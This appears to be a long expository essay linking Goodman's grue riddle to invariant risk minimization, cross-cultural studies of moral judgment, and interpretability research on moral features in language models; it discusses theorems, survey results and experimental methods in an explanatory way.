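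*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* gives an exact threshold for linear mixing. IRM finds the best stable rule if there are more training environments than environmental features, and otherwise it fails. To see why, take an invented example with two environmental features, A and B, each with a noise variance of 1. When the label is +1, their averages are 1 and 2 in the first environment and 2 and 1 in the second. When the label is −1, the signs reverse. Each feature predicts the label better in one environment than in the other, so each fails the test by itself. But the sum A + B averages 3 in both environments, so its relation to the label is the same in both and it passes. If a third environment has averages of 1 and 1, the sum drops to 2 there and fails, and no other weighted combination of A and B has the same average in all three environments. With a third environmental feature,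 however, some combination of the three will usually pass again.

Two environments were enough for the two-bit problem, but that problem has only one spurious feature. A photograph has an enormous number of features that could vary with the environment, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the number of environments to be far smaller. Below the threshold, IRM selects the wrong predictor. Adding A + B to the stable features gives a rule more information about the label, which lowers its training error, and IRM chooses the rule with the lowest error among those that pass the invariance test.

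The result for nonlinear mixing is closer to Goodman's riddle. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs close to those the training environments typically produce, and also uses the environmental features on all other inputs, as ERM would. This has the same form as "grue", with a region of possible inputs in place of a date. Their formula implies that at most about 3 in 100 trillion training inputs fall outside this region when there are 1,000 environmental features and the margin is fairly narrow (1.5, where the smallest allowed is 1). The predictor therefore has almost no invariance penalty, and no realistic data set would contain an input that distinguishes it from a rule that uses only the stable features. On the few inputs outside the region, its error is lower than that rule's, so IRM's practical objective can favour it.

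In a new environment far enough from all the training ones, this predictor behaves like ERM on almost every input. If the relation between the environmental features and the label has reversed strongly enough there, the predictor is almost always wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that success is guaranteed only when the training environments nearly cover all the possible ones, and they note that ERM should then do about as well.

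The proof shows that such a contrived predictor exists, but a network may never arrive at it in training. The IRM networks trained on coloured digits came within a few points of the best invariant rule, so some networks do learn a sensible predictor. But the invariance test gives the sensible predictor and the contrived one practically the same score. If a network learns the sensible one, that is because its architecture and training procedure favour some functions over others for reasons unrelated to invariance.

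### Who sorts the data into environments

The test's verdict depends on how the examples are divided into environments, which the discussion so far has taken for granted. In the original two-bit data, IRM keeps the digit because colour is less reliable in one training environment than in the other. If we pool the two environments and regroup the same examples by whether the digit bit agrees with the label, colour becomes equally reliable in both groups. It is wrong in 15% of each, which is 11.25 of the 75 percentage points where the digit agrees and 3.75 of the 25 where it doesn't.

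| Grouping | Group | Digit wrong | Colour wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original environments | First | 25% | 10% |
| Original environments | Second | 25% | 20% |
| Regrouped | Digit agrees with label | 0% | 15% |
| Regrouped | Digit disagrees with label | 100% | 15% |

In the new groups colour passes perfectly and the digit fails as badly as a feature can. When the colour bit is +1, the average label is 0.7 in both groups, so IRM predicts 0.7 times the colour bit. In the test environment, where colour is wrong 90% of the time, the loss is

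½ (0.1 × 0.3² + 0.9 × 1.7²) = 1.305.

That is worse than both the digit rule (0.375) and ERM (0.985). The examples are the same as before but sorted differently.

Nobody would deliberately sort examples this way, because that requires using the label, but a reasonable grouping could have the same effect. Suppose one clerk labels three quarters of the images correctly, a second clerk reverses every label, and the printer then colours each image to match the final label 85% of the time. Sorting the images by clerk, as many careful researchers would, produces exactly the regrouped data.

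Arjovsky and colleagues are aware of the problem. They note that splitting a large data set at random gives no useful variation, because both halves follow the same distribution and every feature passes the test. Splitting it by an arbitrary variable does give variation, but can create spurious correlations and destroy the invariance the researcher is looking for. They therefore simply require environments that are diverse enough and share an underlying invariance. So whoever sorts the data must already know which divisions leave the important relation intact. Goodman's riddle therefore recurs as a question about how to divide the data into environments, rather than which predicates to project.

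Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that an algorithm can't find the right groups from inputs and labels alone. They describe two possible origins for the same pooled data. One is the original pair of environments, in which the digit is stable. In the other pair, colour is stable, with an error rate of 15%, and the digit is wrong 20% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other. When each pair is mixed in equal parts, the two mixtures are identical, so no method that works only from the mixture can be right in both cases. Their general theorem extends this result to any such mixture of environments in which the spurious features are related to the label.

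They then ran the experiment with real images, using the usual coloured digits and a new version in which colour is the stable feature. At test, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. ERM and two methods that try to manage without environments each did badly on at least one version:

| Method | Uses known environments | Test accuracy, digit stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
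|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL (infers environments from the behaviour of an ordinary model) | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF (emphasizes examples that a biased model gets wrong) | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |

EIIL looks as good as IRM in the digit column, the setting most earlier experiments used. The other column shows that its success depended on a built-in assumption that whatever an ordinary model learns first is spurious. Lin and colleagues accept that some such assumption is unavoidable, but they want people to state it.

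Their own method sorts the examples into groups using only extra information recorded with each one, such as the time or place. It looks for the grouping that makes the invariance penalty as large as possible, while the predictor learns to keep both its error and the penalty low. They prove that this finds the stable features when the extra information meets certain conditions. The restriction to this information matters because an algorithm free to sort by digit and label could produce the regrouping above. So the choice of what to record now partly determines which features count as stable, as the choice of environments did before. This is still an improvement in practice, since it is easier to decide that the date of a photograph might matter than to list the right environments in advance.

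### What the test does remove

The test can still reject some contrived features. Suppose "grue" is defined with a past date, such as 2000, and the gem sorter's data include stones first examined in the 1990s and in the 2010s. Grueness then indicates emeralds in the 1990s and sapphires in the 2010s, so it fails the test. The same happens to any feature whose contrived boundary separates the observed environments, whether the boundary is a date, a border or a style of handwriting.

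Checking fit alone would also have ruled out that version of "grue", because it gets the later stones wrong. The invariance test helps when features are only usually right. Colour fits the pooled two-bit data better, and only the comparison between environments counts against it. Goodman worried about rivals that fit the evidence equally well, whereas here the feature to avoid fits better. Catching such a feature is progress, and it bears on failures that engineers see in practice, such as classifiers that fail to recognise cows on beaches.

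The features that the test does not rule out are those whose boundary lies outside everything observed. They matter more the further the target environments extend beyond the training ones. A gem sorter that will only work in the same mines is less likely to fail because of them than one that will be sent anywhere. Several philosophers have proposed ways to deal with these features, some of which only move the riddle, while others make it smaller.

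### Whether being examined makes a difference

In 1975 Frank Jackson proposed that we should project a predicate only if the things in our sample would still have satisfied it had they not been in the sample. An examined green emerald would still have been green if no one had examined it. It would not have been grue, because an unexamined stone has to be blue to be grue. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, counts this approach among the most popular answers to the riddle. Woodward's interventions give the same result, as in the example of the stone in the closed drawer.

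This does identify a difference between the predicates, but we have to know the counterfactual first. The claim that yesterday's emerald would have been green without the jeweller is a claim about an unexamined emerald, and what unexamined emeralds are like is the question in dispute. Someone who projects "grue" will say that the stone would still have been grue, and therefore blue. Luigi Scorzato makes the general point in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*. To work out what would happen in an unrealized situation, we must choose which of the models that fit the data to reason with, and the riddle concerns that choice. He adds that Woodward's account of explanation relies on a solution for the same reason. Against "grue", then, the counterfactual condition mostly restates the riddle. (Woodward could reply that experiments give direct evidence for many such counterfactuals,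 and for springs and drugs they do, but an experiment before t is still an observation before t.)

Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, add that the condition would not be sufficient even if we knew all the counterfactuals. We could describe each stone in the sample so exactly that no other stone fits the description, and then define a predicate that applies to anything that is exactly like one of the sampled stones or is blue. Every stone in the sample satisfies this predicate, and would have satisfied it even if no one had examined the stone. Projecting the predicate implies that all the other stones are blue. The predicate is like a network that memorizes its training examples. Engineers catch such networks by testing them on held-out examples, and a new green stone would refute the projection in the same way. But we could then add that stone's description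 to the predicate, just as we could add a bracket to the contrived version of Galileo's law.

Thorn and Schurz build their own answer on a related idea. They specify two conditions under which induction is reliable: the sample is random, and the things in the domain would have the same intrinsic properties whichever of them were sampled. (A property is intrinsic if having it depends only on the thing itself and its parts.) They call the second condition domain stability. In a simulation, they drew samples of 100 from a domain of 10,000. For an ordinary property G, the sample frequency differed from the domain frequency by less than 0.04 on average, even in the worst case, when half the domain had G.

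They then tested a grue-like property, G*, which a thing has if it is in the sample and is G, or is outside the sample and isn't G. If everything in the domain is G, then all 100 things in the sample are G* and none of the other 9,900 are. The frequency of G* is 1 in the sample and 0.01 in the whole domain, so the projection is off by 0.99. G* is reliable only when about half the domain is G.

They concede that they could have programmed the simulation with G* fixed independently of the sample, and then G would have been the unreliable one. They reply that being green really is intrinsic. If a speaker of the grue language says that being grue is intrinsic, either that speaker or the green speaker is mistaken about a matter of fact, and both common sense and science support the view that green is the intrinsic property. They don't claim that this would persuade someone who doubts induction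 altogether.

This answer is the right kind, but it solves the riddle only in part. It replaces a separate judgment about every predicate with one general assumption, that looking at things rarely changes what they are like, which people can check in many cases. The evidence that colour is intrinsic still comes from physics and chemistry, so it rests on earlier inductions, and the riddle applies to those too.

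### Facts that break the symmetry

Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that Goodman's riddle relies on a symmetry that rarely exists. The definitions of "green" and "grue" mirror each other perfectly, but our other knowledge about gems may not be symmetrical. Norton says that gems of the same type generally share their physical properties, including colour, while nothing similar holds for the grue versions of those properties. An account of induction that is allowed to use this fact can prefer "green".

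A defender of Goodman can respond by translating that fact too, and everything else in science, into the grue language. Norton answers that a complete translation would leave two descriptions of the same world. He compares this to the idea that everything doubled in size last night. If all processes also took twice as long and all masses halved, then, leaving gravity aside, every law of physics would keep the same form and constants. An emerald that reflected light at 550 terahertz yesterday would reflect it at 275 today, which is infrared, but every clock and prism would have changed to match. Norton sees no reason why "it doubled" and "it stayed the same" should describe different facts, so no theory of induction should have to choose between them.

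Learned features don't allow this way out. If one gem sorter labels a stone from next year's stock "emerald" and another labels it "sapphire", they differ in observable behavior. So for learned features, the solution depends on the facts that break the symmetry. Norton accepts that we have to ask how we know the fact about gems, and that the answer leads to further inductions in gemology and chemistry. He holds that this is true of all induction. He thinks no inductive rule is valid everywhere, and that facts about its own subject warrant each inference.

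If Norton is right, the invariance test cannot be a universal rule. It assumes that the target's link to its causes stays the same across environments, which is one of these local facts. The assumption may hold for the anatomy of cows in every country and fail for the relation between unemployment and inflation. The theorems above are then useful for identifying which fact a researcher needs to establish.

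Corfield, in *Projection and Projectability*, comes to a similar view from machine learning. He points out that if we count time and place among the inputs, extending a regularity to new times or places is a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs come from a different distribution than in training. We normally leave out time and place without thinking, as we leave out fingerprints when we predict how fast someone can run, but Goodman's "grue" is defined partly by time, so time has to be included again.

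In Corfield's view, we use background knowledge to decide which inputs we can ignore. Suppose the top left pixel is dark in 80% of the training images of digits and in 20% of the test images. This doesn't worry us, because we know that a corner pixel has little to do with which digit someone wrote. We would be much less confident if we saw the same numbers but the variables had meaningless names. Background knowledge can also give us reason to distrust a constant pattern. If the first 20 animals we saw of a new species all had a bald patch, we would suspect a skin disease before concluding that baldness was typical of the species.

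Corfield's best example is of leaves that are green in May, June and July, which nobody expects to be green in November. "Green" would pass any test of constancy on those three months of data, but the predicate that works is a grue-like one, "green until autumn and red or yellow afterwards". So a rule that always rejected predicates with a date in them would go wrong here. We know about autumn from other years, which a learner with data from one summer hasn't seen.

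Describing the riddle as a shift in distribution does not solve it, and Corfield doesn't say it does. But it gives engineers a specific question to ask, which is what omitted variables might matter where they will use the model.

### Measurement and simplicity

Scorzato's proposal is the most ambitious of these, because he looks for a general difference between "green" and "grue" that doesn't depend on knowing about gems. He starts from measurement. A single direct measurement gives a value with a margin of error, which is one connected range. For example, nobody reports a single reading of a room's temperature as "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1 degrees".

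If we measure an emerald's colour at about time t, with slight uncertainty about both the wavelength and the time, the result in terms of green and blue is one connected region, in which the stone is green and the time is t give or take a second. In terms of grue and bleen, the result splits in two, because the stone is grue if it was examined just before t and bleen if it was examined just after. Years after t, someone with a drawer of green emeralds also can't tell which are grue without a record of when each was first examined. Scorzato concludes that we can measure grueness only indirectly, with a colorimeter and a clock.

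This asymmetry is not enough by itself, because good theories use many quantities that nobody can measure directly. He therefore combines it with a definition of simplicity. Anyone can make a theory look simple by inventing a symbol for the whole of it, so he counts two formulations as equivalent only if they also allow the same measurements with the same precision. He defines a theory's complexity as the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation, and those assumptions must include the quantities it treats as directly measurable. The grue theory is longer because it needs an extra step to define its main predicate. When two theories are equally accurate, scientists drop the more complex one.

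A speaker of the grue language could object that a sensor might report "grue" directly. Thorn and Schurz imagine such a sensor, but it works by combining information about colour and time, which supports Scorzato. The objection would be stronger if a creature could sense grueness without a clock. Scorzato can reply that we have no evidence of such senses, though this is again a fact about our world and the instruments in it.

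His rule can separate features that the invariance test can't. Rosenfeld and colleagues' predictor uses the stable features near the training data and adds the unstable ones elsewhere. It contains the stable rule plus a boundary and a second rule, so a preference for short assumptions would normally reject it. The two tests rule out more together than either does alone, because invariance rules out colour in the two-bit problem, where colour is as simple as the digit, and simplicity rules out the predictor with the boundary, which passes the invariance test.

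Scorzato aims only to state the rule that scientists already follow when they choose between theories. He doesn't argue that simpler theories are more likely to hold in future, and considers the demand for such an argument a return to Hume's problem. Goodman asked for much the same kind of rule, so by his standard Scorzato's is a serious candidate for an answer. But the rule doesn't guarantee that the simpler feature will keep working. It would lead a learner with one summer's records and no other knowledge of plants to choose "leaves are green" over the longer, correct description.

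## Which moral judgments are stable across human cultures

Cultures can serve as environments, just as hospitals and mines did in the earlier examples. The feature is then a property of an act, such as helping a relative, and the target is people's moral judgment of it. Researchers have compared such judgments across dozens of societies. Some checked only whether people approve of an act, others compared how people rank several acts, and others measured how much weight people give a factor. A judgment can be constant in one of these respects and vary in the others.

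### Seven kinds of cooperation in sixty societies

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the idea that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. It predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. The study used sixty societies from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of anthropologists' descriptions of particular societies. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each of the sixty, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived in each for more than a year. Coders read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and decided whether each one showed that people in the society considered any of the seven behaviours good or bad. Of these, 761 did, and because some covered several behaviours, they produced 962 observations.

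| Behaviour | Considered good | Considered bad | Societies with evidence that people considered it good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 218 | 1 | 54 |
| Helping kin | 214 | 0 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 9 |

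The one exception comes from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anybody. Seven other paragraphs show the Chuuk approving of respect for property.

The low numbers at the bottom of the table don't mean that most societies lack a norm of fair division. Societies that ethnographers had written more about also showed more of the seven norms, so many gaps probably reflect what ethnographers happened to record. The coders also left out general praise for sharing, because it was often unclear whom people were sharing with. Still, nine societies are weak evidence that the norm is universal.

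The coding rules made approval easy to find. A bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, and few writers would describe loyalty in words that sound like condemnation. The theory also allows some exceptions, since people may condemn cooperation that hinders some larger cooperation, as when thieves work loyally together to rob a bank. However, before they conferred, the coders sometimes disagreed about whether a paragraph contained evidence, but never about whether the evidence was positive or negative.

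The direction of the judgment stayed constant for a given behaviour. In a comment printed with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that this does not show that morality consists of cooperation. That would also require showing that people don't moralize other things, and they do moralize sex and the treatment of the dead. Curry and colleagues replied that much sexual morality may turn out to serve cooperation after all. They did not measure how strongly people held each norm or which norm took priority when two conflicted, but their impression was that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others.

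Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to the whole archive using computerized word counts. They listed words for upholding and violating each of the seven norms, expanded the lists with a database of related words, and removed by hand words the database had added based on unintended meanings. Across 256 societies, including the original sixty, they again found evidence of most of the seven norms in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and between ways of getting food.

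Word counts show less reliably than a human reading whether a society judges something good or bad, because a passage can mention loyalty to praise it or to complain about it. Both studies also rely entirely on what ethnographers wrote about each society, so a habit common among ethnographers would look like a constant of human morality, and adding more societies would not remove this error.

### Three trolley problems in 42 countries

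*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) ranks responses to three versions of the trolley problem, and a ranking contains more information than a direction. The responses came from visitors to the Moral Machine, a website built mainly to explore the ethics of self-driving cars. In each version, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone acts. In Switch, a man can divert the trolley to another track, where it will kill one worker. In Loop, he can also divert it, but the trolley will still reach the five unless the one worker's body stops it. In Footbridge, someone can push a large man into the trolley's path to stop it.

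The analysis covers 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country. In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice one life in Switch, less willing in Loop, and least willing in Footbridge. The average rates were 81%, 72% and 51%.

The rates themselves varied a good deal. Americans were much more willing to make the sacrifice than people in China or Japan, for example. Willingness was higher in countries with high relational mobility, where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones (the correlations for the three versions were 0.67, 0.56 and 0.64). Awad and colleagues suggest that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, and that this does them more harm where friends are hard to replace. This is a conjecture, because researchers had shown the loss of trust only in Western societies.

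The gap between Switch and Loop varied widely among countries with small samples, but the differences shrank as the samples grew, as we would expect if the true gap is about the same everywhere. The gap between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as large, and it differed more between countries with large samples than between countries with small ones, so its size probably does depend on culture. An earlier survey of 19 countries found two where Loop seemed more acceptable than Switch, but typical samples there were about 39 people per version, and neither result was statistically significant.

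The participants had all found the same website, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men. Such people may have more in common with each other across borders than with their neighbours, which would make agreement across cultures easier to find.

### Intention in ten societies

Studies in large industrial societies had suggested that people everywhere judge deliberate harm more harshly than accidental harm. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested this with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. People heard stories in which a character hit someone, took someone's bag, poisoned a village well or broke a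 food taboo. The versions differed in whether the character acted on purpose or by accident, or in whether the character had a motive or a reason not to do it.

Across all the societies, intent multiplied by 5 the odds of a judgment one point harsher on a five-point scale. The factor was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo. Intent had the largest effect in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and no significant overall effect in Yasawa (Fiji) or among Himba herders in Namibia.

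The societies differed most in how much intent matters in theft. They did not differ measurably for the food taboo, where intent mattered little in every society. A factor's weight can therefore be constant because it is near zero everywhere, much as a feature that does not depend on its input can pass IRM's test.

In another set of stories, a character hit someone but had a possible excuse. In virtually every society, people largely excused a character who hit an attacker, or who hit someone to get at a bucket and put out a fire. No society excused a character who believed that hitting weak people is good for them. In Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, people treated insanity as a strong excuse, and did the same when the character mistook a play fight for a real one and hit someone to break it up. People in Yasawa treated neither as an excuse.

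Barrett and colleagues conclude that reasons for action play some role in every society, but not the same role everywhere. The claim that they play some role is weak, and Yasawa meets it only because people there accepted self-defence and necessity as excuses. Both involve something a bystander could see, such as an attack or a fire. People in Yasawa did not accept excuses that depended entirely on what was in the character's mind, possibly because some Pacific societies have norms against speculating about other people's motives.

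Each society had only about 32 participants, who judged four stories each, so roughly 16 people judged the intentional version of the theft and 16 the unintentional one. A missing effect for one story in one society is therefore weak evidence that intent didn't matter there. The overall results for Yasawa and the Himba are firmer because they combine all four stories.

### Whether a questionnaire measures the same thing everywhere

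All comparisons of this sort assume that an answer means the same thing in each place. Psychology has its own invariance test for this, called measurement invariance, which is the condition that a questionnaire measures the same trait in the same way in different groups. The usual model of an answer to one item is

answer = τ + λ × trait + noise.

The trait might be how much a person cares about purity. The loading λ is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, and the intercept τ is the answer we expect when the trait is zero. Psychologists test three levels in order:

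- Same structure (configural invariance): the same items go together as measures of the same traits in every group.
- Same loadings (metric invariance): λ is also equal across groups, so researchers can compare how traits relate to other things, such as religion.
- Same intercepts (scalar invariance): τ is equal too, so they can compare the groups' averages.

Suppose a survey item about purity has a loading of 0.8 in two countries, but its intercept is 1.0 in one and 1.6 in the other because the translator chose a milder word. Two people with a trait level of 2, one from each country, will answer 2.6 and 3.2. Someone who compared the countries' averages would conclude that the second country cares more about purity, when only the wording differs.

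In machine-learning terms this is class-conditional invariance. The trait causes the answers, as a disease causes fever, and among people with the same trait level the answers should have the same distribution across cultures. A doctor can diagnose the disease without relying on fever, but here the trait is known only through the answers.

The best-studied moral questionnaires come from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and others developed. It originally proposed that moral judgments everywhere draw on five concerns, or foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The first questionnaire did poorly when a 20-item version was given to students in 27 countries. In each of the first nine, the five-foundation model implied a correlation above 1 between some of the foundations, which is impossible and usually means that the data contain fewer separate traits than the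 model assumes. The researchers then regrouped the items, and the new model ran in six of the next nine countries. On an index where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is good, its fit was 0.87 with the same structure across countries, 0.82 with equal loadings and 0.62 with equal intercepts. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports a better result, finding the five foundations across 30 societies, but the loadings again differed between Western and non-Western cultures.

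Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, wrote a new questionnaire partly in response to such failures. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) It has 36 items and splits fairness into equality, the concern that people get the same, and proportionality, the concern that they get what they earned. The same six-part structure fitted reasonably well among 3,902 people in 19 nations, at 0.896 on the index above. They compared loadings and intercepts using a method that finds a solution in which most values are nearly equal across countries and a few differ a lot. By convention, researchers may compare averages if no more than 25% of the values differ.

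| Foundation | Loadings that differ | Intercepts that differ | Lowest national average | Highest national average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0% | 5.3% | 3.03 (Japan) | 4.38 (Egypt) |
| Proportionality | 0% | 11.4% | 3.14 (Japan) | 4.37 (Egypt) |
| Authority | 0% | 16.7% | 2.67 (Japan) | 4.21 (Nigeria) |
| Equality | 0% | 21.9% | 2.27 (Japan) | 3.56 (Egypt) |
| Loyalty | 0% | 24.6% | 2.66 (Japan) | 4.42 (Egypt) |
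| Purity | 2.6% | 39.5% | 2.51 (Ireland) | 4.19 (Egypt) |

This is a large improvement, but five of the foundations pass at the third level only because the test allows some intercepts to differ. Each foundation has 114 intercepts, one for each of six items in each of 19 nations. For loyalty, 28 of them differ, and one more would have exceeded the limit. Purity clearly fails. The item that varied most compares the human body to a temple.

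Purity also rises more than any other foundation with cultural distance from the United States. The foundation that seems most closely tied to culture is therefore the one whose national averages are hardest to compare. The gap of almost 1.7 points between Ireland and Egypt, on a five-point scale, is probably too big to come from wording alone, but its exact size is unreliable.

If people in one country avoid strong answers, and this lowers their answer to every item in proportion to its loading, the model will still fit perfectly, but people there will appear to care less. Japan has the lowest average on five of the six foundations. Japanese people may care less about nearly everything moral, or they may avoid the top of the scale, and the invariance test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

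Whether a moral scale counts as invariant across cultures can also depend on how strict the test is. *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* examines a scale for moral vitalism, the tendency to see good and evil as real forces that act on people. Its exact tests gave only marginal support for partly equal loadings across groups, while a test that tolerates small differences supported partly equal intercepts.

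A more recent survey of 67 countries, *Who Cares More About Having Moral Traits?* (2026), measured how important it is to people to have moral traits and to be seen as having them. Petrova (2026) reports on the survey in *Women globally place higher importance on moral identity than men*, and writes that people all over the world consider morality part of who they are. Women generally valued moral traits more than men did, and younger people in highly competitive societies cared a lot about showing theirs. This adds to the evidence that people everywhere want to be moral, but it doesn't show which acts they agree about.

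### Galton's problem

Some of the sixty societies are related, so they are not all separate pieces of evidence. Societies may share a custom because they inherited it from a common ancestor or copied it from their neighbours. Francis Galton raised this objection in the 1880s to the anthropologist Edward Tylor's comparison of marriage customs, and anthropologists call it Galton's problem.

The strength of a claim of universality depends heavily on the number of independent cases. Suppose that none of sixty independent societies disapproves of some behaviour. If 5% of all societies did disapprove, the chance of a sample of sixty including none of them would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so we can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% do. If the sixty societies provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, 26% of all societies could disapprove and we would still have about a 5% chance of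 seeing none.

A standard formula shows how quickly the number can fall. If societies come in groups of m, and two societies from the same group have a correlation of ρ, then n societies are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The sixty societies of Curry and colleagues come from six regions, with about ten in each. If ρ were 0.1 within a region, they would be worth about 32 independent societies, and if it were 0.3, about 16. (These correlations are invented.) The theorems on how many environments an invariance test needs have the same weakness in practice, because a near-copy of an environment hardly counts as a new one.

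One way to make the evidence from different societies more independent is to choose societies that are far apart. Curry and colleagues used a random sample, stratified by region, that earlier researchers had designed for this purpose, but they say it does not solve the problem completely. Alfano and colleagues had four times as many societies, but probably much less than four times as much independent evidence, because the full archive contains more closely related societies.

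Another remedy is to use standard errors that account for similarity between neighbouring nations, as Atari and colleagues did. In one of their analyses, concern for equality and concern for proportionality were more independent in nations culturally closer to the United States. The correlation was 0.40, with an adjusted standard error of 0.32. They had a measure of cultural distance for 14 nations, and the textbook formula for 14 independent cases gives a standard error of about 0.26. The adjustment therefore seems to have increased the standard error by about a fifth, although the correlation would not have been clearly different from zero in either case.

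Researchers using phylogenetic methods, which come from evolutionary biology, build a family tree of societies, usually from their languages, and estimate how often a norm appeared or disappeared along the branches. If twenty societies descend from one ancestor and all approve of revenge, a simple count gives twenty agreements, but the tree may show that the norm arose only once. The twenty societies are still stronger evidence than one that the norm is stable if it survived on all their branches while other norms changed.

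A tree does not capture borrowing, such as the spread of a religion or a legal code. Barrett and colleagues wanted small-scale societies partly because moral and legal ideas have spread between large ones in recent history. For the same reason, their finding that people in all ten societies accepted self-defence as an excuse deserves some extra weight.

### Thin and thick features

The moral judgments that are most stable across cultures are thin. A thin moral feature gives only the direction of a judgment under a broad description, such as "helping kin is good". A thick one also specifies how much a factor counts, in which cases, and against which other factors.

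Thin features are partly constant because each society fills in the details. Respect for property had the most support of the seven norms, but Curry and colleagues noticed that who could own what varied considerably, and in some societies people could own one another. "Respecting others' property" is therefore a little like "grue", in that it stays linked to approval because the acts it covers change from one society to another. A description that covers the same acts everywhere, such as "returning a runaway slave", would probably not have been judged the same way in every society.

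Fairness is similar. In their comment on the paper, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cite an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The harder worker thought a proportional split was fairer and the other player preferred an equal one, though both could agree that dividing things fairly is good.

Thin features also don't settle what to do when values conflict. The philosopher David Wong, another of the commentators, gives an example from Confucianism. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. Both valued family loyalty, so a survey of whether they approved of it would show no difference between them.

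The features in these studies therefore pass at different levels:

| Feature | What was constant | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Helping kin or returning favours is good | Direction, wherever there was evidence (47 and 43 of 60 societies) | Apparently, priority over other duties |
| Self-defence excuses hitting someone | Direction, in virtually all of ten societies | How complete the excuse is |
| Sacrificing one to save five is worst in Footbridge | Ranking, in 42 countries | Rates of approval, and the gap between Loop and Footbridge |
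| Intention makes a wrong worse | Only that reasons or circumstances count somewhere in each of ten societies | Weight, from none to very large |
| Authority matters | Structure, loadings and most intercepts in 19 nations | How much people care about it |
| Purity matters | Structure and nearly all loadings in 19 nations | Intercepts, and apparently how much people care about it |

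## Moral features of language models across languages, wordings and kinds of norm

Language models are easier to experiment on than societies. Researchers can ask a model the same question in six languages, change a single word of it, or alter a quantity inside the network, and see whether the answer changes. Altering an internal quantity is close to what Woodward means by an intervention, and researchers cannot do this to a culture. Identifying what the quantity represents is harder. Some features that look moral turn out to be something else under the right comparison.

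### How researchers find a moral feature

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its network consists of layers, and after each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. Researchers look for moral features in several places:

- A direction is a pattern that runs through the whole hidden state. To find one for cruelty, researchers average the hidden states for texts that describe cruelty, average those for similar texts that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. A new text's feature value is how far its hidden state lies along this direction. Researchers can also add the direction to the hidden state while the model runs, a technique called steering.
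- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the hidden state as a sum of a few components from a large set. Each component is a feature, and researchers work out what it responds to by looking at the texts that activate it most.
- An attention head is a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Researchers run the model on two versions of a sentence, copy one head's output from the first run into the second, and measure how far the answer moves.

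All these methods depend on the comparison texts. If the cruel texts also mention blood more often than the others, the direction for cruelty will partly track blood, much as the cow classifier's feature partly tracked pasture.

### The same heads for morals, manners and prudence

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, start from prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model may complete with "justified" or "wrong". A component that changes the answer could be responding to the moral content, to the fact that someone's conduct is up for judgment, or merely to the word "morally". To separate these, they wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a word or so, where one version is better than the other by some standard. Five people who did not know the intended standard rated the pairs, and 227 survived:

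| Standard | Pairs | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting the tent before a trip | Forgetting the tent before a trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting the host at a party | Avoiding the host at a party |
| Taste | 24 | Trimming the hedges of a mansion | Hacking the hedges of a mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying a surprising statistic | Trusting a surprising statistic |
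| None (a thing or situation) | 40 | The harvest after steady rain | The harvest after severe drought |

(The table shortens some of the phrases.) They showed the pairs to 14 open models with and without the word "morally". A model's verdict on a phrase is the total probability it gives to 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", minus the total for 14 disapproving ones.

Liga and colleagues had already picked out, in each model, the ten heads that looked most moral on an older set of prompts. They then measured those heads' share of the total effect on the verdict in the new pairs. Suppose copying one head's output changes the verdict by 0.06, and the effects of all the heads, measured one at a time, add up to 0.60. That head's share is 10%. If the ten heads are specifically moral, their share should be larger on the moral pairs than on the pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence.

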